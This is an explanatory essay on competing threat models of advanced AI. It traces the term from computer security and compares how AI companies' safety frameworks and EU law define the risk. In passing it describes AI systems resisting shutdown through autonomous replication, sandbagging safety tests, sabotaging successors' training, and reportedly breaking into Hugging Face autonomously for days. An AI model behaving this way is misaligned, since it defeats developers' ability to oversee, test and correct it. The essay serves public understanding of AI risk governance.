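# Competing threat models of advanced AI, and whether they can be used side by side

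## What a threat model is and what goes into one

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which assumptions. In discussions of advanced AI, the large harms considered include a pathogen built with a chatbot's help, an attack on a power grid, an AI system that its operators can no longer switch off, and a slow transfer of work and decisions to machines until people have little say left. Companies use threat models to decide what to test before a release, legislators to decide what to regulate, and researchers to decide what to work on. These groups often use different threat models, and it isn't obvious whether they disagree or have just divided the work. The term is now in common use. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes how her AI safety job at Google DeepMind often requires her to talk to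 executives, at Google and elsewhere, about what the threat models are.

### Threat modelling in computer security

The term comes from computer security, where the simplest threat models fit on a sheet of paper. In its leaflet *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asks ordinary people to write down what they want to protect, from whom, how likely they are to need the protection and how bad a failure would be. It also asks how much trouble they are willing to go to and who their allies are. The leaflet distinguishes what someone could do from what they are likely to do. For example, a phone company could publish a customer's private data, but it probably won't.

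Professionals use more precise terms. In W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets the web's technical standards, the threat actor is the source of the trouble and the threat is an event that could do damage. The attack is how the actor brings that event about. It exploits a vulnerability (a weakness) and damages an asset (something of value). If the asset is a person, the damage is called harm. For example, a thief in a café who wants to get into a stranger's bank account is a threat actor. Reading the traffic on the café's wireless network is the attack, and a bank website that sends passwords unencrypted is the vulnerability.

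In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) define a threat model by the abilities that a designer assumes an attacker has. Their standard assumption for the internet is that nobody has broken into the two computers exchanging messages, but that the attacker controls nearly everything between them and can read, delete, alter or forge any message. Many real computers do have intruders in them, but engineers make this assumption because it is extraordinarily hard to protect a conversation when the attacker is already inside one of the machines, and because almost any system falls to an attacker with enough resources and patience. Rescorla and Korver therefore use a threat model both to identify the threats that the designer will deal with and to put the others explicitly out of scope.

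Security practitioners never settled on one method of threat modeling. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, dates Microsoft's first written method to 1999 and reports that colleagues used "threat" both for the attacker and for whatever might go wrong. An analyst can start from the asset, the attacker or the software. Microsoft started from the software. Its engineers drew how data flows through a product, marked the places where one side has more privileges than the other, and checked each part of the diagram for known kinds of problems. Starting from the attacker suited Microsoft badly because the maker of widely used software can hardly estimate the resources and motives of everyone who might attack it. AI companies have the same difficulty. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, Shostack declined to claim that they were,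 since he thought approaches could only be more or less useful. Years later, he and fourteen other practitioners took the same view in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, advising analysts to make several representations of a system because no single view is ideal.

Security engineers who draw three diagrams of a product are all describing one system, which they can inspect. According to W3C, threat modelling is distinguished by always starting from the parts of a particular system. Much of the worry about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so the engineers' practice doesn't easily support keeping several threat models of AI side by side.

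### How the term passed to AI

AI researchers borrowed the term and broadened it, partly by dropping the requirement of an attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, which some AI risks don't have. He notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The objection is fair, but AI researchers still use the term in the broader sense.

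They also had to replace the diagram of an existing system with a forecast. The most influential statement of how to do so is Rohin Shah's talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. He gave it in February 2021, shortly after joining DeepMind, to people interested in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, describes a threat model as a story that leads from today's world to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One can then judge a piece of research by how much less likely it makes that story.

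Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build the dangerous AI system, and a "risk model", which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Since many people use "risk model" to mean a threat model with probabilities attached, "harm pathway" is a clearer name for the second part.

Shah's examples show what goes wrong when one part is missing. Take the old worry about a utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest score on some fixed measure of value. The harm pathway is clear, because staying in operation and gathering power and resources will help the agent whatever its goal. One can even propose remedies, such as agents that optimise only mildly or that learn their goal from human behaviour. But Shah's slide leaves open how likely a powerful AI system is to resemble a utility maximiser, because the story has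 no development model. Deep reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models both seemed to him plausible routes to powerful AI, but without a harm pathway he could not say what would make them safe.

He adds that both parts must be about the same AI system. A writer can easily break this rule by using language models to argue that the system is plausible and utility maximisers to argue that it is dangerous, which produces a threat model that describes neither kind of system.

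Shah's own attempt, "bad generalization", starts from neural networks that acquire general skills through training on diverse tasks. He thought powerful AI would more likely than not arise this way. In his scenario, the world then changes, for instance through a pandemic, and the AI system adapts competently and keeps having large effects, but no longer the ones people want. He could derive research directions from this, such as inspecting what concepts a network has learned, searching for situations in which it generalises badly, or having it fall back on a safe policy in unfamiliar conditions. Still, he concluded that the field had no compelling examples of either part.

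*Threat Models (AI)*, by Dougherty and Pfau, added Shah's definition to the reference pages of the Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers publish. The definition covers only existential catastrophe, which is too narrow for a company worried about hackers, but its division into a development model and a harm pathway still works if it includes lesser harms. If the threat is an attack using an AI system already on sale, the development model is trivial and all the difficulty is in the harm pathway. A sceptic can dispute either part of a threat model in which an AI system turns on its makers some years from now.

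### A map of all threats, or one piece of it

In one forum exchange, researchers disagreed about whether a threat model should cover the whole space of threats or one part of it. The exchange began when someone asked why so few concrete threat models for AI catastrophe existed in writing. The researcher who answered guessed that one reason was that any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, which makes writing one demoralising. He also objected to the question, because he thought of a threat model as a model of the whole space, which people can make for themselves, and didn't think there was a short list of threat models to discover. Another participant used the term for each part of a divided space of threats, much as a security engineer picks one set of attacker abilities to defend against. He then doubted his own comparison, since the engineer presumably hopes that the chosen set includes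 every attack that will actually happen.

Whether two threat models conflict depends on whether they cover all the dangers of advanced AI or only some of them. Two models that cover all the dangers conflict if one includes a large danger that the other excludes. Models of different dangers can both be right, since a terrorist with a chatbot and an AI system with aims of its own could both be real dangers. Such models conflict if they rest on incompatible claims about the same AI systems, for example about whether ordinary training produces systems that pursue long-term goals. Otherwise, people are disagreeing about which danger is largest and should get the money and the legislation, and that requires a view of all the dangers.

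Most published AI threat models cover only part of the risk, though their proponents often defend them as if they covered all of it. *Threat Model Literature Review* reflects both the variety of partial accounts and the interest in a single overall one. It sorts existing accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe into categories, and in an accompanying post the reviewers offer a single "consensus threat model".

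### Six questions

Whoever writes a threat model for AI takes a position on six questions, openly or not.

1. Who or what starts the harm? It may be a person with a plan, an AI system, or some mixture. It may also be no one in particular: Chin includes cases in which many AI systems interact and nobody can trace the damage to one of them.

2. By which steps? Chin's simplest sketches have three: an AI system with biological skills, the release of an agent, mass injury and death. Real pathways need far more, and the detail matters because every step is a place to intervene. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes the complaint that companies mostly test what an AI system can do, which is only the source of the risk. Such tests can miss how attackers behave, whom they target and the precise path to harm.

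3. What counts as harm? Shah counts existential catastrophe. Chin sets the bar for "catastrophic" at something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and legislators have drawn lines of their own.

4. Compared with what? For an attacker the usual baseline is what the same person could do without the AI system, and the difference is the uplift. Outside misuse, people often leave the baseline unstated. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ties control to the setting and getting of goals, and concludes that the potential for losing some of it to AI has existed for a long time. Anyone who accepts that definition has to explain how much *advanced* AI adds.

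5. Over what time? An attack may take a weekend. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, also allows for a version that builds up through drift and dependency, with no single event to point to.

6. What evidence would count against it? A prediction that AI will "significantly" help attackers is hard to refute, which is one reason why some researchers want numbers. Security teams ask a milder version, the last of the Manifesto's four questions: did we do a good enough job? Attackers tend to supply the answer. For catastrophes that have never happened nobody does, and a holder can always reply that the danger begins with more capable systems. The reply may be correct. It still leaves the holder owing an account of which result, at which level of capability, would change their mind.

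### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is people using an AI system to do harm. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposed dropping this distinction, while noting that it was about the only thing all the event's speakers agreed on.

The boundary between misalignment and misuse is hard to draw because the same case can be both. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned to those whose intended objectives it pursues. If an employee secretly trains a company's AI system to serve him, the system is aligned to him and misaligned to the company, and the case is also one of misuse.

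Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Misalignment can lead to it, but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Uuk and colleagues point out that strong enough safeguards might keep a misaligned AI system under control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that a malfunction could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment. People can also give up control by delegating decisions to AI systems until nobody understands them well enough to step in.

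Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether control can be regained. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the International AI Safety Report, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill cited by Stix and colleagues is much broader and includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that includes a customer-service bot that gives tax advice. Stix and colleagues respond by rating twelve scenarios from the literature on severity and persistence, then dividing them into three degrees. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of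 control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. Without a grading like this, people who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

### One AI system, three questions

Suppose a company has trained an AI system that, without human help, finds unknown flaws in widely used software and works out how to exploit them.

The company's safety team will ask whether a customer could use a new AI system to carry out an attack that was out of reach before. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that describes such an attack, the end-to-end compromise of a fully patched computer environment that follows the best security practices. The developer promises to do threat modelling whenever it expects a new system to go well beyond the current frontier, to find out whether the system poses "novel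 risks". The word "novel" means that the system is compared with tools already on the market. If those tools find the same flaws, the new system adds little risk, however alarming the flaws are. If it does add risk, the team checks whether the system has crossed a capability threshold, the level at which company policy requires stronger safeguards.

A regulator will ask whether the company has met its legal obligations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's Code prescribes a full risk management process around major deployment decisions, such as a first release or a significant update, and that providers must also track and report serious incidents. So the regulator wants to know which large-scale harms the company considered, what it did about them before release, and how soon it will tell the authorities if something goes wrong. The regulator's remit clearly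 includes harm to a hospital that runs the flawed software but has never bought the company's product.

The loss-of-control researcher doesn't need to assume an attacker, and asks what this AI system could do with its skill if it pursued an aim that nobody gave it. The software that confines the system, records its actions and can shut it down has flaws too. Stix and colleagues would look at where the system runs and for what purpose, which tools and networks it can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same system is much less of a worry on an isolated test machine than on the company's own network with an administrator's password.

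A good test of the AI system's hacking skill would be useful to all three. Uuk and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion and autonomous replication, abilities that matter for both misuse and loss of control. The remedies overlap less. Training the AI system to refuse suspicious requests helps against a criminal customer but does little about a system that acts without being asked. The isolated test machine no longer protects anyone from criminals once the company starts selling access.

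## How AI companies model the risk

A company's safety team works from a safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when they appear. An older comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In December 2026, the versions in force at these four appear to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1; and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. The frameworks have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI.

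### From a severe outcome to a safeguard

OpenAI starts by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then traces a pathway to such a harm. For a biological attack, the pathway has five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

Companies then work out what an AI system would have to be able to do to open that pathway to more people. OpenAI defines this with capability thresholds. A system reaches "High" if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment with no human involved.

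OpenAI then tests for the capability by running automated evaluations on every covered AI system before release. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a system has reached a threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts, check whether the automated scores reflect what the system can actually do. Testers use a version of the system that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker might manage the same setup. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished system. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

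OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a system that reaches the High threshold, and during development for one that reaches Critical. To show that it has guarded against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the system will refuse to help, that monitors will catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned system, it can argue, for instance, that the system can't carry out the harm alone, reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out, or lacks the permissions to do damage.

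In Shah's terms, this kind of threat model has a detailed harm pathway and hardly any development model, because the company can check the AI system it has just trained without much speculation. But the check only covers dangers that somebody anticipated and knew how to test for.

### Which risks count

Meta's first framework, published in 2025, covered only risks that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits that framework as an influence on its own criteria, which are nearly the same four (with "severe" for "catastrophic") plus a requirement that the risk be measurable.

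OpenAI considers a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. A risk is net new if nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, and OpenAI suggests using those of 2021 as the baseline. A familiar kind of attack can also count as net new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a less capable attacker. A risk is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel the harm at once, or if there is no feasible way to stop it once the process is under way. A risk is measurable if the company can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm.

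OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it didn't meet the framework's criteria, and argued that many of the problems with persuasive AI need society-wide solutions. But Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Both companies started from severe outcomes and worked back to the capabilities that could cause them, so the method alone doesn't determine which capabilities a framework covers.

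Other risks are missing from the main categories because OpenAI can't yet study them well enough. The company keeps a second list of "research categories", which it investigates without setting High and Critical thresholds for them. The list includes autonomous replication, which is the ability of an AI system to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep going. It also includes sandbagging, where a system performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. Nuclear weapons are on the list because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The three main categories therefore cover the dangers that seemed severe and that the company also thought it could measure, so they aren't OpenAI's ranking of the dangers.

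Gradual disempowerment is especially hard to fit into the companies' threat models. It might count as irremediable if people noticed it only when they could no longer reverse it, but no pre-release test of a single AI system would come close to tracking it.

### Uplift and its baseline

The "net new" condition is a test of uplift. If *p*₀ is an attacker's chance of success with the baseline tools and *p*₁ is the chance with the AI system, uplift can be measured as the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀. The two can give very different impressions. In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack that would kill a million, and a chatbot raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The ratio is ten and the difference is only 0.09 percentage points, which seems negligible, but expected deaths rise from 10,000 a year to 100,000.

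OpenAI's threshold for novices requires "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's equivalent requires that the AI system "significantly help". Neither company quantifies these terms. A study of individual attackers also doesn't measure whether a chatbot encourages more people to try. If 300 people made the attempt instead of 100, expected deaths would triple even if each person's uplift stayed the same.

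The choice of baseline matters as much. OpenAI compares its AI systems with the tools available in 2021. For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI systems of 2023. Fixed dates help companies catch danger that builds up gradually. If a company compared each new system with the previous one, a long series of small steps could add up to a large danger without any step counting as significant.

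Both companies can still take their competitors into account, though. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic may argue that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from the chief executive, the board, and a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These precautions are sensible, but several companies could still each truthfully say that they add little to a risk they have created together.

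An uplift test also needs an attacker whom the AI could help, so it doesn't apply when the worry is that an AI system might sabotage its own developer. Companies then have to ask what the system can do, what it has access to and how it tends to behave. The test also omits the help that defenders get. OpenAI worries about hacking partly because AI may upset the balance between attack and defence, yet its cyber thresholds describe only the attacking side. They don't count the benefit of an AI system finding a flaw for a hospital's engineers a week before a criminal finds it.

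### Where the frameworks differ

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that biological weapons and automated AI research belong in a framework. Beyond that they have drawn up rather different lists.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
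| Size of harm | Existential threats, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Biological and chemical thresholds | Known weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: a substitute for scarce world-class specialists | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop dangerous new threats, or completes the whole process without people |
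| Cyber thresholds | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| AI-run AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
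| Misalignment | A threshold of its own, based on the system's abilities and on how far people rely on it | No threshold of its own; safeguards against it depend on other thresholds |
| Internal use | Risk reports cover internal systems that pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than earlier ones | High cyber: misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Critical in any category: safeguards during development |

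The most striking difference is that Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Hacking skill that would put an AI system at OpenAI's highest cyber level wouldn't by itself cross any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other concerns through its usage rules and separate research. Hacking skill could still matter under its misalignment threshold, since an AI that can break into computer systems has more opportunities for sabotage.

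Because progress compounds, the gap between Anthropic's twofold and OpenAI's fivefold threshold for speeding up AI research is larger than the difference between two and five. In Anthropic's worked example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which gives AI developers the equivalent of 9 times as much computing power. At double the rate, they would get two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. OpenAI's Critical threshold, apart from its clause about a superhuman research agent, requires a fivefold speed-up, which on Anthropic's illustrative figures would be 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, in a year. A company whose research ran at three times its normal speed could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold while remaining at High under OpenAI's. Anthropic adds that automation must plausibly explain the speed-up, since hiring or new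 data centres could also produce one.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how an AI system is used as well as on its abilities. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Two copies of the same system could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold, a view shared by the loss-of-control researchers in the previous section.

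OpenAI's arrangement has already led to a dispute. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first AI system at the High cyber level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts claimed OpenAI had failed to apply the misalignment safeguards its framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that they are required only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the system had not demonstrated such autonomy.

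The framework's text gives some support to each side. OpenAI's phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the description of the risk, but not in the list of safeguards beside it. On OpenAI's reading, a mandatory safeguard depends on long-range autonomy, which is a research category and so has no High or Critical threshold. That is a poor way to write a rule, whoever was right about GPT-5.3-Codex. The AI systems that broke into the company Hugging Face that July reportedly operated on their own for days, and Fortune notes that this would seem to meet the autonomy condition.

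Google DeepMind has added a warning stage below its main thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. An April 2026 update to its announcement of the Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these levels trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but not yet critical. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, to protect better against insiders and well-funded criminals. A lower level makes sense if capabilities grow quickly, because a company that waits until an AI system crosses the main threshold will start building its defences too late.

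Meta covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and starts in each domain from specific catastrophic outcomes. It treats loss of control as a full domain, while OpenAI handles it mostly through conditions attached to other categories.

### The case for thresholds

The companies have a good argument for working this way. A team can find out within a week whether an AI system solves laboratory problems that stop most novices, whereas a dispute about whether AI will turn on people can go on indefinitely. The test also concerns something the developer controls. OpenAI can't do much about how many people want to release a pathogen, but it can decide who gets access to its product and what the product refuses to do. Thresholds also apply before anybody has been hurt. OpenAI notes that past releases are a good source of evidence on existing risks, but that new kinds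 of harm may require significant safeguards even if they have never occurred.

Thresholds can also get a large organisation to act. Anthropic counts this among the past successes of its policy, saying that ambitious but achievable requirements made the company do work that would otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities.

Still, Anthropic has retreated from part of this case. According to GovAI, its original policy required specific protections at each capability level, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, after more than two years of learning about its benefits and shortcomings. In the current version (Anthropic, 2026), the company writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that an AI system has passed a threshold, or which protections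 will then be enough. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, but concedes that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations alone, mainly because of competition. In its view, if one developer paused and the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, an AI system that crosses its automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

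The argument about competition is serious and may be right, but it weakens the claim that thresholds concern what a developer controls, because Anthropic itself says the overall risk depends on what several developers do. It also changes what a company without adequate protections must do at a threshold. The old policy required it to stop, while the new one requires it to explain itself in risk reports that it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. External review is mandatory only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or when a report covers an AI system past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information.

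*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside study from December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found in the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and a systematic way of looking for unknown risks.

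This kind of score is based on documents, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also published new versions since. But the complaint about numbers still applies to the two frameworks in the table. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but never says what probability would be low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use but objected that its sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to much.

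### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's handling of an upcoming AI system called Astra in the summer of 2026 is an example of a threshold in use. After several days of internal evaluations and on the advice of experts, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the system at that level, which no earlier system had reached. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

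OpenAI took substantial precautions before it was certain of the risk, which suggests that it takes its thresholds seriously. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the finding of 7 August, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and put work involving Astra under the strictest security requirements. A significant number of computing jobs stayed paused until they could meet those requirements. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest systems intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

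The threshold was only part of the reason OpenAI acted. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, which involved a different unreleased system, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The episode also exposed a gap in the framework. The April 2025 text has a short rule for AI systems at Critical, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its systems reached Critical.

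In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new legal requirements, but it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and left it in place. On 18 August, it announced that it would revise the framework. It has since published two more documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives early guidelines for the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes OpenAI's reviews at each stage of development. Neither appears to be the promised revision, and the April 2025 text still seems to be the latest published version of the framework.

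OpenAI can fairly say that it did specify safeguards, in its August and September announcements, and that it slowed down while it built them. But some training of Astra continued under the new controls during August, so "halt further development" did not mean a complete stop in practice. OpenAI also worked out what a Critical standard requires when it already had a system that might need one and was under commercial pressure to release it. Companies set standards in advance to avoid deciding under those conditions.

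The most lasting change may be that safeguards now apply earlier. OpenAI's framework mostly concerns release, with extra rules for internal use and for systems at the Critical level. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has concluded that it should train frontier systems without live internet access, and it monitors all internal use that involves tools. A system must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers. These changes bring OpenAI closer to the threat model of the loss-of-control researchers, who think a system can be dangerous long before anyone outside the company has access to it.

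### Opus 5.5 between two biological thresholds

That September, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones.

Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern different attackers. CB-1 concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who could make or obtain a known weapon with the AI system's help. CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. An AI system meets this threshold if it could replace the specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and so guide the team through designing and using a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

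CB-1 is already hard to test, because nobody can ethically run the full experiment. CB-2 is even harder, because evaluators would have to compare the AI system with a few hundred people on work that is mostly secret or has never been done, and then judge whether success on separate parts of that work amounts to success on the whole. Definitions at this level are also still changing. Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold in May, four months before applying it to Opus 5.5. A finding of "not reached" therefore depends much more on expert judgement than the companies suggest when they describe thresholds as measurable.

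If Anthropic has misjudged Opus 5.5, the practical consequences are smaller than one might expect. At CB-1 Anthropic commits itself to what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters on conversations, exemptions only for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. At CB-2 it would extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use, and would share the most worrying pathways with policymakers. It recommends a far more demanding standard to the industry at CB-2, under which even a well-funded group should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy of the model. That would probably take security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own. A misjudgment would therefore mean that the protections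 it has committed itself to lack a wider set of filters, while most of the other missing protections are ones it only recommends and no company is bound to adopt.

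## How regulators and legislators define the risk

A law about AI risk contains a threat model, mostly in its definitions. The drafters decide whose harm counts, how much harm is enough, and which causes and AI systems the law covers. Following the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry (2025) says in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that every risk-based regulator has to decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, even if it never acknowledges doing so. In EU meat inspection, for example, the risk is to public health, and inspectors measure it by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*. Injuries to slaughterhouse workers fall outside that definition of risk, so another law has to deal with them.

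### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose AI poses a "systemic risk". (The Act says "general-purpose AI model" for what a company like OpenAI trains, and "AI system" for the products that people build with it.) The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the Act's definitions as they stood in May 2026, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

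- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the AI's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through the companies that build products on the AI.

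In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to simplify how its rules are put into practice.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is very broad. It specifies no number of deaths, attacker or time limit, so it could cover a slow decline in the quality of public debate as well as an epidemic. It also includes almost nothing about how the harm would happen. The Act uses a cruder measure to settle which companies have the duties. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate other models.

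The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this into something a safety team can work with. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The chapter itself, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has providers identify risks in two ways. They must always assess four "specified" risks:

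- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

They must also draw up their own list of risks from the five kinds of harm in the Act and decide which are systemic. The examples they must consider include major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy, the environment and non-human welfare.

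A provider that follows the Code has to assess every specified risk, even one that doesn't fit its own criteria. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework three months before the Code appeared, but the Code requires companies that follow it to assess harmful manipulation. The Code also lists possible sources of risk other than capabilities. These include an AI system's tendencies, such as seeking power or acting without regard for the law, and its circumstances, such as how many people use it. The list also includes the balance between attackers and defenders, which OpenAI's cyber thresholds leave out.

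### "State of the art" risk modelling

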